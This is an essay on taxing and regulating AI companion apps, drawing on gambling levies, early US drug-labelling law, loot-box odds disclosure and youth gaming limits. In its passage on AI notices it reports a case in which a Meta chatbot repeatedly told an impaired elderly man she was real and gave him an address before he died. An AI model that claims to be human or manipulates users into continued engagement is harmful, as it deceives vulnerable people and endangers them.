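A levy is a small charge on an industry that pays for dealing with the harm it causes. British gambling companies used to decide how much to give to research and treatment, and some gave as little as £1 a year. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of their takings after prizes, with most online operators paying the top rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, with half going to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research.

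At these rates the levy is far too small to change how much people gamble, but it lets researchers and clinics work without asking the industry for donations. Their income still rises with gamblers' losses, so it would be better for a public body to decide who gets the money.

A similar levy on AI companions would be easy to collect but would raise little from dedicated apps. At 1.1 percent, Character.AI would have paid about $58,000 a month at its peak, or about $700,000 a year. That might pay for a good study of teenage users, but not for a treatment service. Raising more would mean charging the makers of general assistants, and legislators would have to decide how much of those companies' revenue comes from companionship.

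### What a tax would do to companion use

Nobody has published a reliable price elasticity for AI companions. If it were −0.5, as for alcohol, raising the price of a $9.99 subscription by 20 percent, to $11.99, would cut the number of subscriptions by about 10 percent.

That is different from a 10 percent cut in use. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of conversation costs the user nothing, before or after the tax. If 90 of 100 subscribers talk to their companion for 20 minutes a day and the other ten talk for four hours, together they spend 70 hours a day talking. Those who use the app least are the most likely to cancel. If ten of them leave, total use falls by less than 5 percent, and the ten heaviest users carry on as before. Some of those who cancel may also go back to a free version with advertising.

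A subscription should help in one way, because people decide on it in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest using the same principle to sell "sin licences". The government would set a high tax on each purchase, but people could buy an exemption beforehand, when they are not tempted. Those who would rather not indulge wouldn't buy the licence, and the tax would then help them resist. An unlimited companion subscription has no later charge to hold anyone back. A closer equivalent would be a plan in which users choose their hours for the month ahead and pay a steep rate for any extra.

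### Choosing what to tax

In *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* (2019), Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky recommend taxing sugary drinks by the gram of sugar instead of by the ounce of liquid, because the sugar does the damage. AI companions have no ingredient that is as easy to measure. A warm manner seems to increase attachment, but tax inspectors can't measure it, so a government would have to tax something else that roughly tracks the harm.

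| What the government taxes | Likely effect on heavy use | How a firm could avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Little, because extra hours stay free | Bundle the companion with other services and give it a low share of the price |
| Hours | Strong, because the heaviest users cost the firm most | Count only the seconds when the user is typing or the app is replying |
| Messages | Strong for text, but none for voice calls | Combine several short messages into a long one |
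| Advertising revenue | Depends on what it costs to run the app | Move to subscriptions, or sell the advertising cheaply through a sister company |
| In-app purchases | Fairly strong, because heavy users buy most | Replace credits with an unlimited monthly pass |

An hourly tax would target heavy use most directly. At 5 cents an hour, the firm would owe $6 a month for someone who talks four hours a day, out of a $9.99 subscription, and 50 cents for someone who talks 20 minutes a day. The firm would then have a good reason to stop sending notifications that draw heavy users back. If the first hour of each day were exempt, the firm would owe nothing for the lighter user and $4.50 for the heavy one. But the exemption is meant to apply per person, and a user with two accounts could get it twice. The government would also have to trust the firm's records or inspect them, and for general assistants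 it would need a way to exclude hours spent on other tasks, such as spreadsheets.

Hours of use are still an imperfect measure of harm. If the firm passed the tax on to users, a widower who enjoys spending three hours every evening with an AI companion would pay for a problem he doesn't have, and he may be less able than most people to find other company.

A tax on advertising revenue can discourage companion firms from prolonging conversations, because they have to pay for computing. If an hour of conversation brings in 10 cents of advertising and costs 8 cents to run, the firm gains by prolonging it. A 25 percent tax cuts the income to 7.5 cents, so the firm loses money on every extra hour. A percentage tax on slot machines does not reduce the owner's incentive to encourage play, because another game costs almost nothing. As computing gets cheaper, the advertising tax will also have less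 effect on companion firms' incentives.

In-app purchases are the most practical thing to tax where firms sell credits, as Wrtn does. The tax would apply to each purchase, as it does with a bottle of spirits, and app stores that process the payments already have the records. But a high tax on credits would push firms towards unlimited passes, which remove the one moment when a user has to decide whether to continue. Any of these taxes would also favour open-weight models that people run at home, because those involve no sale to tax.

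### Proposals to tax attention

The best-known proposals are for social media, and they tax advertising or users rather than hours of use. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed a progressive tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising, hoping to push companies towards subscriptions. Maryland passed a tax of 2.5 to 10 percent on digital advertising revenue in 2021. In 2024 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson called for a 50 percent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. If AI companion companies moved to subscriptions, they would no longer earn more from longer conversations, but users would pay nothing extra for heavy use.

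In 2025, Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, proposed charging social media companies 50 cents a month for each active user in the city above the first 100,000, with the money going to mental health services. Small companion apps would probably fall below that threshold. A larger company would owe the same 50 cents for someone who opened the app once a month as for someone who stayed up using it every night.

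## Labels, published odds and proof of safety before sale

Buyers can't judge whether a product is worth its price, taxed or not, if they don't know about ingredients such as the morphine in teething syrups. Congress first required medicine makers to list these ingredients on the label. Sellers could still promise false cures, so Congress then tried to punish those claims. Finally, it required makers to show that a medicine was safe before they sold it. Loot-box rules mostly resemble the labeling requirement, while the AI companion laws borrow from both labeling and proof of safety before sale.

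### The 1906 Act

The U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906), which took effect on January 1, 1907, required medicine labels to give the quantity or proportion of any alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, chloroform or cannabis in the bottle. The list also included chloral hydrate (a sedative), acetanilide (a painkiller) and eucaine (a local anaesthetic). Makers did not have to name their other ingredients. A morphine syrup stayed legal as long as the label gave the amount of morphine.

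The Act also prohibited any statement on a package or label that was "false or misleading in any particular". It applied to goods that crossed state lines and to sales in the territories and Washington, D.C., but not to newspaper advertisements. Chemists at the Department of Agriculture tested samples, and the department reported violations to federal prosecutors. The maximum fine for a first offence of shipping a mislabelled medicine was $200.

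Shopkeepers could protect themselves from prosecution by getting a signed guarantee from the manufacturer or wholesaler that the goods complied with the Act. Some makers advertised this guarantee. AIHP's *A Brief History of Drug Advertising and Regulation* reproduces an advertisement for a pine-tar syrup "guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", and a Dr Johnson put similar words on his treatment for cancer. Customers might well have thought that the government had tested these products and found that they worked.

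### False cures and the Johnson ruling

The case against Johnson tested whether the Act covered false promises of a cure. Prosecutors charged him with shipping medicines from Missouri to Washington under labels that he knew falsely implied they were effective against cancer. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Johnson.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress had meant the Act to cover only false statements about what a medicine was, possibly including its strength and purity. The Act's examples of mislabelling all concerned identity. Congress had also given the testing to chemists, who could find out what was in a bottle but were an odd choice for judging medical effects. Because the Act punished sellers whether or not they meant to deceive, Holmes doubted that Congress had wanted it to cover "mistaken praise". He left open whether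 Johnson would have broken the law if the bottles had contained only water. Three justices dissented. The government had argued that cure-all claims were the main form of mislabelling in the patent-medicine trade, so a law that ignored them would do little about it.

Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited false and fraudulent claims of a cure. The U.S. Supreme Court later held that the amendment required an actual intent to deceive, so prosecutors had to prove what the seller believed. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes how hard that was. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman from Pittsburgh, sold an extract of horsetail weed called Banbar as a treatment for diabetes. In court, the government produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for Barlett.

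### Proof of safety from 1938

In the 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had taken over enforcement of the Act, put together an exhibition of products that the law had failed to stop, which a reporter called the American Chamber of Horrors. It included Banbar, as well as Radithor, a radium tonic that killed its users slowly. Every product in the exhibition was legal, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's history of the agency.

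By 1937, a bill to replace the Act had been stuck in Congress for years. That year, a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug. It had dissolved the drug in a chemical relative of antifreeze and had not tested the mixture. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 107 people, many of them children. In 1938, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law also banned false claims of a cure on labels, whether or not anyone could prove fraud.

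Under the 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug succeeded automatically if the FDA did not act on it in time. Congress ended this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. The FDA then had to approve each new drug explicitly, and the maker had to provide evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug worked. The agency also had to assess the effectiveness of every drug introduced since 1938, according to the FDA's *Part III*.

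### Opiate addiction after the labels

The 1906 label was most likely to work with opiates, because it gave buyers a fact they lacked and could act on. Courtwright (1992), in *A Century of American Narcotic Policy*, estimates that the United States had as many as 300,000 opiate addicts around 1900, or about one person in 250. Most were not looking for a thrill, and many had started taking morphine for an illness. About two-thirds of those addicted to medicinal opiates were women.

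New cases of this kind became rarer after the turn of the century. Courtwright credits the Act, journalists such as Samuel Hopkins Adams who exposed the patent-medicine trade, and more cautious doctors. The labels probably sped up a decline that had other causes, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. By a commonly repeated estimate, sales of medicines containing opiates fell by about a third once makers had to label them. But opiate use per person was already falling after 1900, largely because doctors prescribed less, and Consumers Union's *The Pure Food and Drugs Act* places the peak of addiction in the 1890s.

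Labels did less for people who were already addicted. Some quit, but Courtwright thinks most went on taking morphine. Accurate labels made this a little safer, since users could know what they were taking. Labels were also more or less the only control for just a short time, because the Harrison Act of 1914 restricted the supply.

### Sales of patent medicines as a whole

Americans kept buying patent medicines. *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (Troesken, 2010) gives spending per person in 2009 dollars, and the growth rates below are calculated from those figures.

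| Period | Spending per person at the start | Spending per person at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860–1889 | $2.94 | $12.69 | 5.2% |
| 1889–1919 | $12.69 | $26.07 | 2.4% |
| 1919–1939 | $26.07 | $44.89 | 2.8% |

Troesken dates the slowdown to the early 1900s and connects it with the start of federal regulation. That may be right, but these dates are too far apart to show it, and growth did not slow further after 1919. AIHP describes a gradual decline of patent medicines as the pharmaceutical industry gained ground. Both accounts could be true if spending on other drugs rose faster than spending on patent medicines. The products may also have improved, since some of what Americans bought over the counter in 1939, such as aspirin, worked.

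The Act seems to have changed who made the medicines. The average firm had stayed about the same size for a century but grew sharply after 1905, which Troesken attributes to the new law. Larger firms can presumably spread the cost of complying over more bottles.

### Why buyers kept trying failed cures

Economists would normally expect buyers to give up on a product that never works. Troesken built a model to explain why these buyers didn't. Suppose that a cure is worth *V* to a patient, that a bottle costs *p*, and that the patient believes it has a chance *c* of working. The bottle is worth buying if *cV* is at least *p*. Troesken assumes that

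*c* = 1/(*k* + *f*),

where *k* is the patient's medical knowledge, with 1 meaning complete ignorance, and *f* is the number of failures the patient has seen.

If a cure is worth $500 and the patient knows nothing, the first failure cuts what he would pay from $500 to $250, and the second cuts it to $167. Each further failure lowers it by less. After 499 failures he would still pay $1, the usual price for a bottle of sarsaparilla, a root-based tonic. His estimate of the chance of a cure approaches zero but never reaches it, so a bottle is always worth trying if it is cheap enough.

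Troesken then replaces *f* with *f* to the power *a*, so that *a* measures how strongly failures discourage people. After 100 failures, the same patient would pay about $45 if *a* is 0.5, but only 5 cents if *a* is 2. He argues that *a* was unusually low for patent medicines. Its value mattered little anyway, because sellers' advertising created false successes to offset the failures. Sellers printed invented testimonials, gave old mixtures new names, and added laxatives or sedatives so that patients would feel an effect. A patient who felt drowsy or more regular might buy a second bottle, and his neighbours would take this as a sign that the medicine worked.

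A useless medicine can sell better than an effective one. If a different one of four people falls ill each year, a medicine that cures them sells one bottle a year. A medicine that doesn't work sells one bottle in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and four in the fourth, as long as the sick keep buying it. Brokers traded in lists of such customers. In 1906 a Boston medical journal quoted a broker who promised that patients "will keep on trying new remedies until they die" and who had seven million of their letters for sale or rent.

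### Hope or addiction

Troesken gives several reasons to doubt that addiction explains why customers came back. Of 21 leading brands whose ingredients he lists, only three contained opium, and the rest contained nothing stronger than alcohol. Someone who wanted opium or morphine could buy it more cheaply from a druggist, in most states without a prescription. One of the three opium brands, Wistar's Balsam of Cherry, nearly went out of business when its owner stopped advertising it, whereas addicted customers should have kept buying it without the advertisements.

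This is good evidence that opium doesn't explain the whole market, but weaker evidence about alcohol. Troesken argues that alcohol was not the draw because patent medicines cost far more per unit than beer or spirits. But a churchgoing woman who could keep a tonic on the shelf and not a bottle of whiskey might have paid the higher price. The number of brands is also a poor guide to the number of dependent customers. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, the most popular of the opiate teething medicines, is not among the 21. A minority of dependent customers could also have accounted for a large share of some brands' sales.

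The model is limited because Troesken chose a formula in which belief never reaches zero, and he did not estimate *a* from data. In a version he rejects, an ignorant patient gives up after five failures, and the market collapses. His version is believable because it fits much else about the trade, such as the constant advertising and the endless new brands.

If he is right, most buyers of patent medicines were making a poor bet on bad information, not using them compulsively. A label stating the alcohol content does not change a buyer's estimate of the chance of a cure. This would explain why the 1906 Act could help to reduce opiate addiction while total sales kept rising.

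Companions might keep some customers in the same way. A chat relieves loneliness for a while, but the benefit mostly disappeared in the longer trials. A user who feels better every evening has reason to think the app is working, as the drowsy patient did, and can go on thinking so for years. Unlike the patient, the user gets real relief while it lasts, and that may be all some users want.

### Publishing the odds of loot boxes

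Publishers know the odds of getting each item in a loot box, but players usually don't. China was the first country to require disclosure. Since May 2017, publishers there have had to post these odds in the game or on its website.

*Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China. Of those 91 games, 87 disclosed the odds, but only five showed them automatically on the page where players buy the boxes. In the others, players had to look for them. The rule let firms choose where to publish the odds, and few chose the place where they were most likely to deter a purchase. Blizzard, the publisher of *Overwatch*, began selling in-game currency to Chinese players with loot boxes as a free gift, which the gaming press saw as a way around the rule.

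Most players still seem to have found the odds. Xiao, Fraser and Newall surveyed 879 players in China for *Opening Pandora's Loot Box* (2022) and found that 85 percent of loot-box buyers had seen them. Of those, 19 percent said they had spent less as a result, or about 16 percent of all buyers. The survey relied on players' own accounts of their spending and had no comparison group, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. It also does not show whether the players who cut down were the ones with a problem.

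People find odds hard to use. If a rare character has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each box, a player who opens 100 boxes still has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power 100) of not getting it, though the player may expect 100 to be enough. To be 90 percent sure of getting the character, the player would have to open 230 boxes, which would cost $460 at $2 a box. A publisher could show that dollar figure on the purchase page, which would be more useful than "1%". But a player who already knows the odds and can't stop would learn nothing new from it.

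### Notices that the companion is an AI

The AI companion laws also require a label, but users usually already know what it discloses. New York's 2025 law requires operators to state that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. California's law, SB 243, is less demanding. An earlier draft had a similar rule for all users, according to the California Assembly. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the final version requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking that the chatbot was human. The maker of an app that openly sells AI companions could therefore argue that it owes adults no notice.

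Some people are misled, however. In 2025 Reuters reported that a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke, died after falling while hurrying to catch a train. He was on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him she was real and had given him an address. Meta displayed a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. A larger notice might have helped, but stopping the chatbot from claiming to be a person would probably have been more useful, since he was reading its messages and not the notice. Even on Holmes's narrow reading, the 1906 Act made it an offence to state falsely what a product was.

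A notice may reduce some of the comfort that companions give users who already know they are talking to an AI. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. Feeling heard was the main reason companions relieved loneliness in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues.

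Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that repeated notices could do harm. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else may find it painful to be reminded that nobody is there, most of all during a crisis. They also point out that people often confide in chatbots because they are not human and won't judge or gossip. Their argument draws on related research, not on a trial of the notices themselves. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned regular companion users to see such notices or not, though one would be cheap to run. Until someone does, a single clear notice at the start looks safer than one that interrupts the conversation every few hours.

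A label is more useful when it contains something the user doesn't know. Few users know how many hours they spent with a companion last month, or whether a message that seemed spontaneous was scheduled to bring them back. An app could easily show both. As with the opiate labels, this would mainly help people who were not yet dependent.

A notice about what the product is also wouldn't stop a company from making false promises about what it does. Johnson went free in 1911 because of the same gap in the law. A company that claims its companion will cure loneliness is in a weaker legal position than he was, because American consumer law now covers deceptive advertising whether or not the seller meant to deceive. But enforcers would still have to show that the claim was misleading or unsupported, which is easier if the law already required the company to do a study.

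### Break reminders

*California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires a notification at least every three hours of continuing interaction when the operator knows the user is a minor. The notification must remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. China's measures require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children.

Few conversations probably last that long, because users of an app like Character.AI presumably spread their hour or so a day over several sessions. A student who starts chatting at nine in the evening and means to stop at eleven would get China's reminder at eleven. California's would appear at midnight and again at three in the morning. A child who chats for 40 minutes six times a day would spend four hours on the app and might not see either reminder.

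When reminders do appear, most people dismiss them. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online gambling site that began showing slot players a message after 1,000 games in a row. About 1 percent of the roughly 4,200 sessions that got that far ended at the message, some nine times as many as had ended at that point before the site introduced it. When TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used the app for an hour, their average use fell only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024.

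Companions differ from these products and might be better at getting users to stop. A character that says it is getting late and that it will be there tomorrow could be more persuasive than an on-screen message, but also more manipulative. An operator that earns money from longer conversations would have to design the character against its own commercial interest.

Eichen and Leong report that California's Adam's Law repeals the three-hour reminder. Operators that admit children must instead use protective default settings, which Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote both laws, says only a parent can change. This moves the decision from the child to a parent and builds the protection into the product instead of relying on a notice.

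### Assessments and audits before release

China and California have also adopted rules resembling drug approval. The table compares them with the American drug laws. Its last column matters most because regulators are often short of staff.

| Rule | What the maker must do before sale | What happens if the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US medicines, 1906 | Put the listed drugs on the label | The sale goes ahead |
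| US medicines, 1938 | Apply with evidence of safety | The application succeeds after a set time |
| US medicines, 1962 | Prove safety and effectiveness | The maker cannot sell |
| Companions in China, 2026 | Assess the service and file the report | App stores can list the app if the filing is in order |
| Companions in California, from July 2027 | Assess the risks to children, if it admits them | The release goes ahead |

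In China a provider must repeat its pre-launch safety assessment when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The repeat assessment covers services large enough for a rare harm to affect many people. If one user in 1,000 comes to serious harm, a service with 100,000 monthly users already has 100 such cases. Preventing harm therefore depends on the assessment at launch, when the company has the least evidence.

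The December 2025 draft of the measures called for providers to report how many users they had, how long people used the service and how they dealt with users at high risk. These facts are useful to a regulator, but they don't prove safety in the sense of the 1938 law, because a company can report them all accurately without showing whether users are better or worse off.

California's assessment applies to a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. According to Eichen and Leong, it must cover the following harms to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Compulsive use is not named. A company could decide that a child who chats until three every morning has not suffered severe psychological harm, and leave compulsive use out of its assessment.

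The law may not require much testing either. A digest of a mid-2026 version of the bill, published by CalMatters, refers to a summary of the results of "any evaluation" of each harm. If the final text keeps this wording, a company that has done few evaluations will have few results to summarise. Operators must also undergo independent audits, but these check whether the company has followed the law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* says the audit reports are confidential, so parents and researchers could not use them to compare apps. They would have only the child safety policy that each operator writes and must publish.

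The assessments could still do some good, because a company that has written down a risk to children and then ignored it will struggle to explain that document in court. But companies could also advertise their apps as "safety assessed", misusing the assessments as the 1906 guarantee was misused. Legislators could prevent this by banning any mention of an assessment or audit in advertising.

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, has proposed a public-health approach to AI companions, which would regulate them more like medicines. Such an approach is attractive because it does not depend on users reading notices and acting on them. If it went as far as the 1962 rule, the company would bear the burden of proof and could not sell a companion until a regulator approved it.

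Requiring proof of benefit from every chatbot character would be a heavy burden for a product that most people use without trouble, and it would close most of the market. Nobody has to prove that a novel is good for its readers. It is more reasonable to require such proof from an app that claims to treat loneliness or depression, because that is a claim about health. For other companions, the 1938 standard of safety alone would fit better, though it is unclear what would make a companion safe.

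### What a safety trial would measure

A trial for a new medicine compares outcomes for people who take it and people who don't. For a companion, the first difficulty is deciding which outcomes to measure. Failed attempts to cut down, distress when the app is unavailable, lost sleep, and time spent with other people would be better measures than hours of use, for the reasons given earlier. A trial could also measure the gap between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues found, since it appeared within a month.

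The verdict would depend on what the app is compared with. In the student texting trial, the chatbot did as well as a journal but not as well as a human texting partner. A company would prefer to compare its app with nothing. A regulator deciding whether to allow a warm, confiding companion would learn more by comparing it with a plainer version of the same app, as in Kirk's trial, because users would probably switch to something like that if the warm one were not on sale.

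The trial would also have to be large. Suppose that 2 percent of people in the comparison group use their chatbot compulsively and the new companion raises this to 3 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or nearly four times as many in total as Kirk's team recruited. Rarer harms are even harder to detect. If none of *n* users comes to serious harm, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, they would need 30,000 users without a single case, and an app with 20 million users could still have up to 2,000 cases.

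An AI companion may also change before a trial can show whether it is safe. A diagnosis of gaming disorder normally requires a year of symptoms, and few companies keep the same language model for a year. A medicine stays the same chemical throughout a trial, but by the time a regulator approved a companion, its maker would probably have replaced the model, and users would have written thousands of personas that nobody had tested. Freezing the approved version would keep the evidence valid but would also stop the company from fixing faults.

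Drug regulators have dealt with milder versions of this problem. The maker of a generic drug does not have to repeat the original trials. As Meadows explains, it has to show that the same amount of the active ingredient reaches the bloodstream over the same time. A companion company could likewise show that its new model scores no higher than the tested one on a measure of relationship-seeking behaviour. This would be much quicker than a trial, but it only works if the measure captures whatever causes the harm, and the evidence on that comes mainly from one team's experiment. The FDA now lets makers of medical devices that use AI describe in advance the changes they plan and the tests they will run, so that they don't need a new approval for each update.

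The FDA also sometimes approves a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, if the maker agrees to confirm a real benefit later. For companions, the early sign could be separation distress after four weeks. The company would then have to follow its users for a year and withdraw the feature if they did badly.

Companies could do that follow-up more cheaply than any university. Online services routinely test changes by giving them to only some users. An app with 1 million users could keep a randomly chosen 5 percent, or 50,000 people, on the old version for several months after an update. The company could see whether the new version led to more late-night sessions or more people deleting the app and coming back, and it could ask a sample of users about sleep and loneliness. The regulator would need the results of every test, including those of versions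 the company decided not to release. Otherwise the company could run ten tests and report only the best result.

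## Age limits

Legislators can set an age limit if they decide that a product is unsuitable for children, without having to show that it is unsafe for everyone. They can bar minors from the product, limit them to a restricted version, or have it rated and let parents decide.

### Minimum ages for alcohol and tobacco

Age limits on sales can work reasonably well even when many young people evade them. Every American state has had a minimum drinking age of 21 since 1988. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) compared people just under 21 with people just over it. The number of days people drank rose by 21 percent at that birthday, and deaths rose by 9 percent, mainly from road accidents, alcohol and suicide. The two groups were almost the same age, so the law is the most likely cause. But people under 21 were clearly drinking already, or the jump would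 have been much larger.

Delaying legal access to alcohol by a few years seems to do lasting good rather than only postpone problems. Norberg, Bierut and Grucza (2009) used the fact that states had changed their drinking ages at different times. Adults who had been able to buy alcohol legally before they were 21 had 31 percent higher odds of an alcohol use disorder, and the difference persisted into their forties and fifties. Nobody knows whether an age limit on AI companions would have a similar lasting effect.

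Needham, a town in Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2005, when the towns around it had not. Kessel Schneider and colleagues (2016) found that the share of Needham's high-school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 13 to 7 percent between 2006 and 2010, compared with a fall from 15 to 12 percent in nearby communities. This is only one town, and its students could have bought cigarettes in the next one. A plausible explanation for the larger drop is that teenagers get many of their cigarettes from slightly older friends, and a 15-year-old knows more 18-year-olds than 21-year-olds.

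That mechanism would be weaker for companions, because a teenager can use an older brother's account for as long as they know the password, while a friend who supplies cigarettes has to keep buying them.

### South Korea's night-time curfew

From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m. The main aims were to prevent internet addiction and help children sleep.

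The curfew had very little effect on sleep or internet addiction. *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight* used national surveys of students aged 13 to 18 from 2011 and 2012. It found that the curfew lengthened sleep by a minute and a half and cut the predicted probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points, but the probability of being among the heaviest internet users rose by 1.6 points. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, also found no practically significant reduction in internet use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) mention in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, a study of China's gaming limits, that internet use reportedly declined only in the curfew's first two years.

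One reason is that the curfew did not cover mobile games, which became much more popular while it was in force. A child whose computer game stopped at midnight could keep playing on a phone. The Asia Business Daily's *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains* lists this gap among the government's reasons for ending the curfew.

The country's Constitutional Court upheld the curfew in 2014. The Korea Economic Institute describes a later shift in public debate towards teenagers' right to make their own decisions and parents' right to set their own rules. In August 2021 the ministries responsible announced that they would abolish the curfew, which they said was outdated and had no positive effect, as Bahk reported in *Korea to lift game curfew for children*. The government kept a separate system that lets parents of under-18s block games at times they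 choose. Only game companies with annual sales above 30 billion won have to offer it.

### China's limits on playing time

In November 2019 China limited under-18s to 1.5 hours of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Since September 2021 they have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with their real identities, and games log minors out when their time is up.

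The largest study of these limits, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), used playing records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7 billion hours of play by 2.4 billion game profiles in the 11 weeks before and after the 2019 rule. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77 to 0.88 percent, an odds ratio of 1.14. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a ratio of 2 as practically important. Several other countries had larger increases over the same weeks, so they did not conclude that the rule had backfired.

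They also followed 10,000 individual profiles and looked at the weeks around the stricter 2021 rule. Heavy play did not fall in either case.

These records do not include players' ages, so minors' share of heavy play is unknown. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020. If they accounted for the same share of heavy play in the Unity games, a rule that ended all heavy play by minors would have lowered the overall rate from 0.77 to about 0.72 percent. That drop is less than half the size of the increase that occurred, so the study could easily have missed the effect of a completely successful rule. Zendle and colleagues call the missing ages a key limitation but still think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation.

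The study also covers only part of the market. Unity's records come mainly from small developers, which may check ages less carefully than Tencent does. Some young players may have moved to these games when the big companies started logging them out.

Surveys of young people did find a reduction. In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang compared high-school students under 18 with slightly older ones, before and after the 2021 rule. The rule cut minors' internet use by about 56 minutes a day, or 21 percent. It also cut the share who played games at all by about 10 percentage points, from 58 percent.

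*High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. Their reported gaming time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 94 percent said they had complied with the rule. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the rule allows three in an ordinary week. The researchers suggest that offline games, which the rule doesn't cover, may account for the difference. Some children may also have been reluctant to admit breaking the rule.

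Yang and colleagues followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Those who started with high scores for smartphone addiction cut their gaming from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week, and their average score fell below the threshold for addiction. The rule may not have caused these declines, because people chosen for unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time, and the study had no comparison group unaffected by the rule.

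The limits probably reduced minors' gaming, at least in games from companies that enforced them, but evasion was common. Wang cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account, and Yang and colleagues mention grandparents who hand over their phones. There is little evidence that playing less benefited children. Wang found no improvement in grades, study time or health, and students' own ratings of their well-being fell slightly.

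### Ratings and loot boxes

An advisory rating leaves the decision to parents, so its effect depends on whether they notice and act on it. Since September 2024, Australia has given new games with paid loot boxes a rating of at least M, which means they are not recommended for children under 15. A football game that would otherwise suit any age gets an M if it sells random packs of players, but a ten-year-old can still buy it because the M rating is only advice. Games with simulated gambling get R18+, and shops may not sell those to minors. Games that already had a rating kept it, including many of the most popular ones.

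Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the new ratings changed what children spend. Research on earlier labels is not encouraging. Xiao (2023) looked at popular games with loot boxes on Google's app store and found that 71 percent lacked the loot-box label that the rating system required. In an experiment by Nije Bijvank and colleagues (2009), children and teenagers found a game more appealing when its label said they were too young for it.

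Brazil now uses age ratings more like a ban. A child-protection law passed in September 2025, which took effect in March 2026, forbids loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to be played by them, judging by the game's age rating. A publisher can remove the loot boxes or accept an adult rating and keep minors out. The adult rating may well be cheaper for a game with few young players, but children would then lose the whole game because of one feature.

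### Australia's under-16 rule for social media

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Platforms that fail to do so risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January 2026, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator.

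Australia has only about 2 million people aged 10 to 15, so many of these must have been second accounts or accounts that nobody used. The figure shows that platforms can find many underage users when they have to, but not how many of those children opened new accounts with a false age, borrowed a parent's or kept watching videos without logging in. Finding out whether they are better off would take much longer than a few weeks.

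### How the companion laws treat minors

California, New York and China all rely mainly on restricted versions, though China also bars minors from some kinds of companion entirely.

| | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 | China, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check ages | Every operator that does not protect all users as if they were children | Every operator that offers the listed features | Every provider |
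| What minors can use | A version with protective settings, if the operator admits them | A chatbot without the listed features | A "minor mode", with no virtual partners or relatives |
| Time limit | One hour a session and two hours a day, by default | None | Yes, as part of the minor mode |
| What parents can do | Change the default settings, or block access for under-16s | Nothing under this law | Consent for under-14s, see summaries of use, block characters and limit spending |

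Eichen and Leong explain that a separate California law requires phone and computer operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

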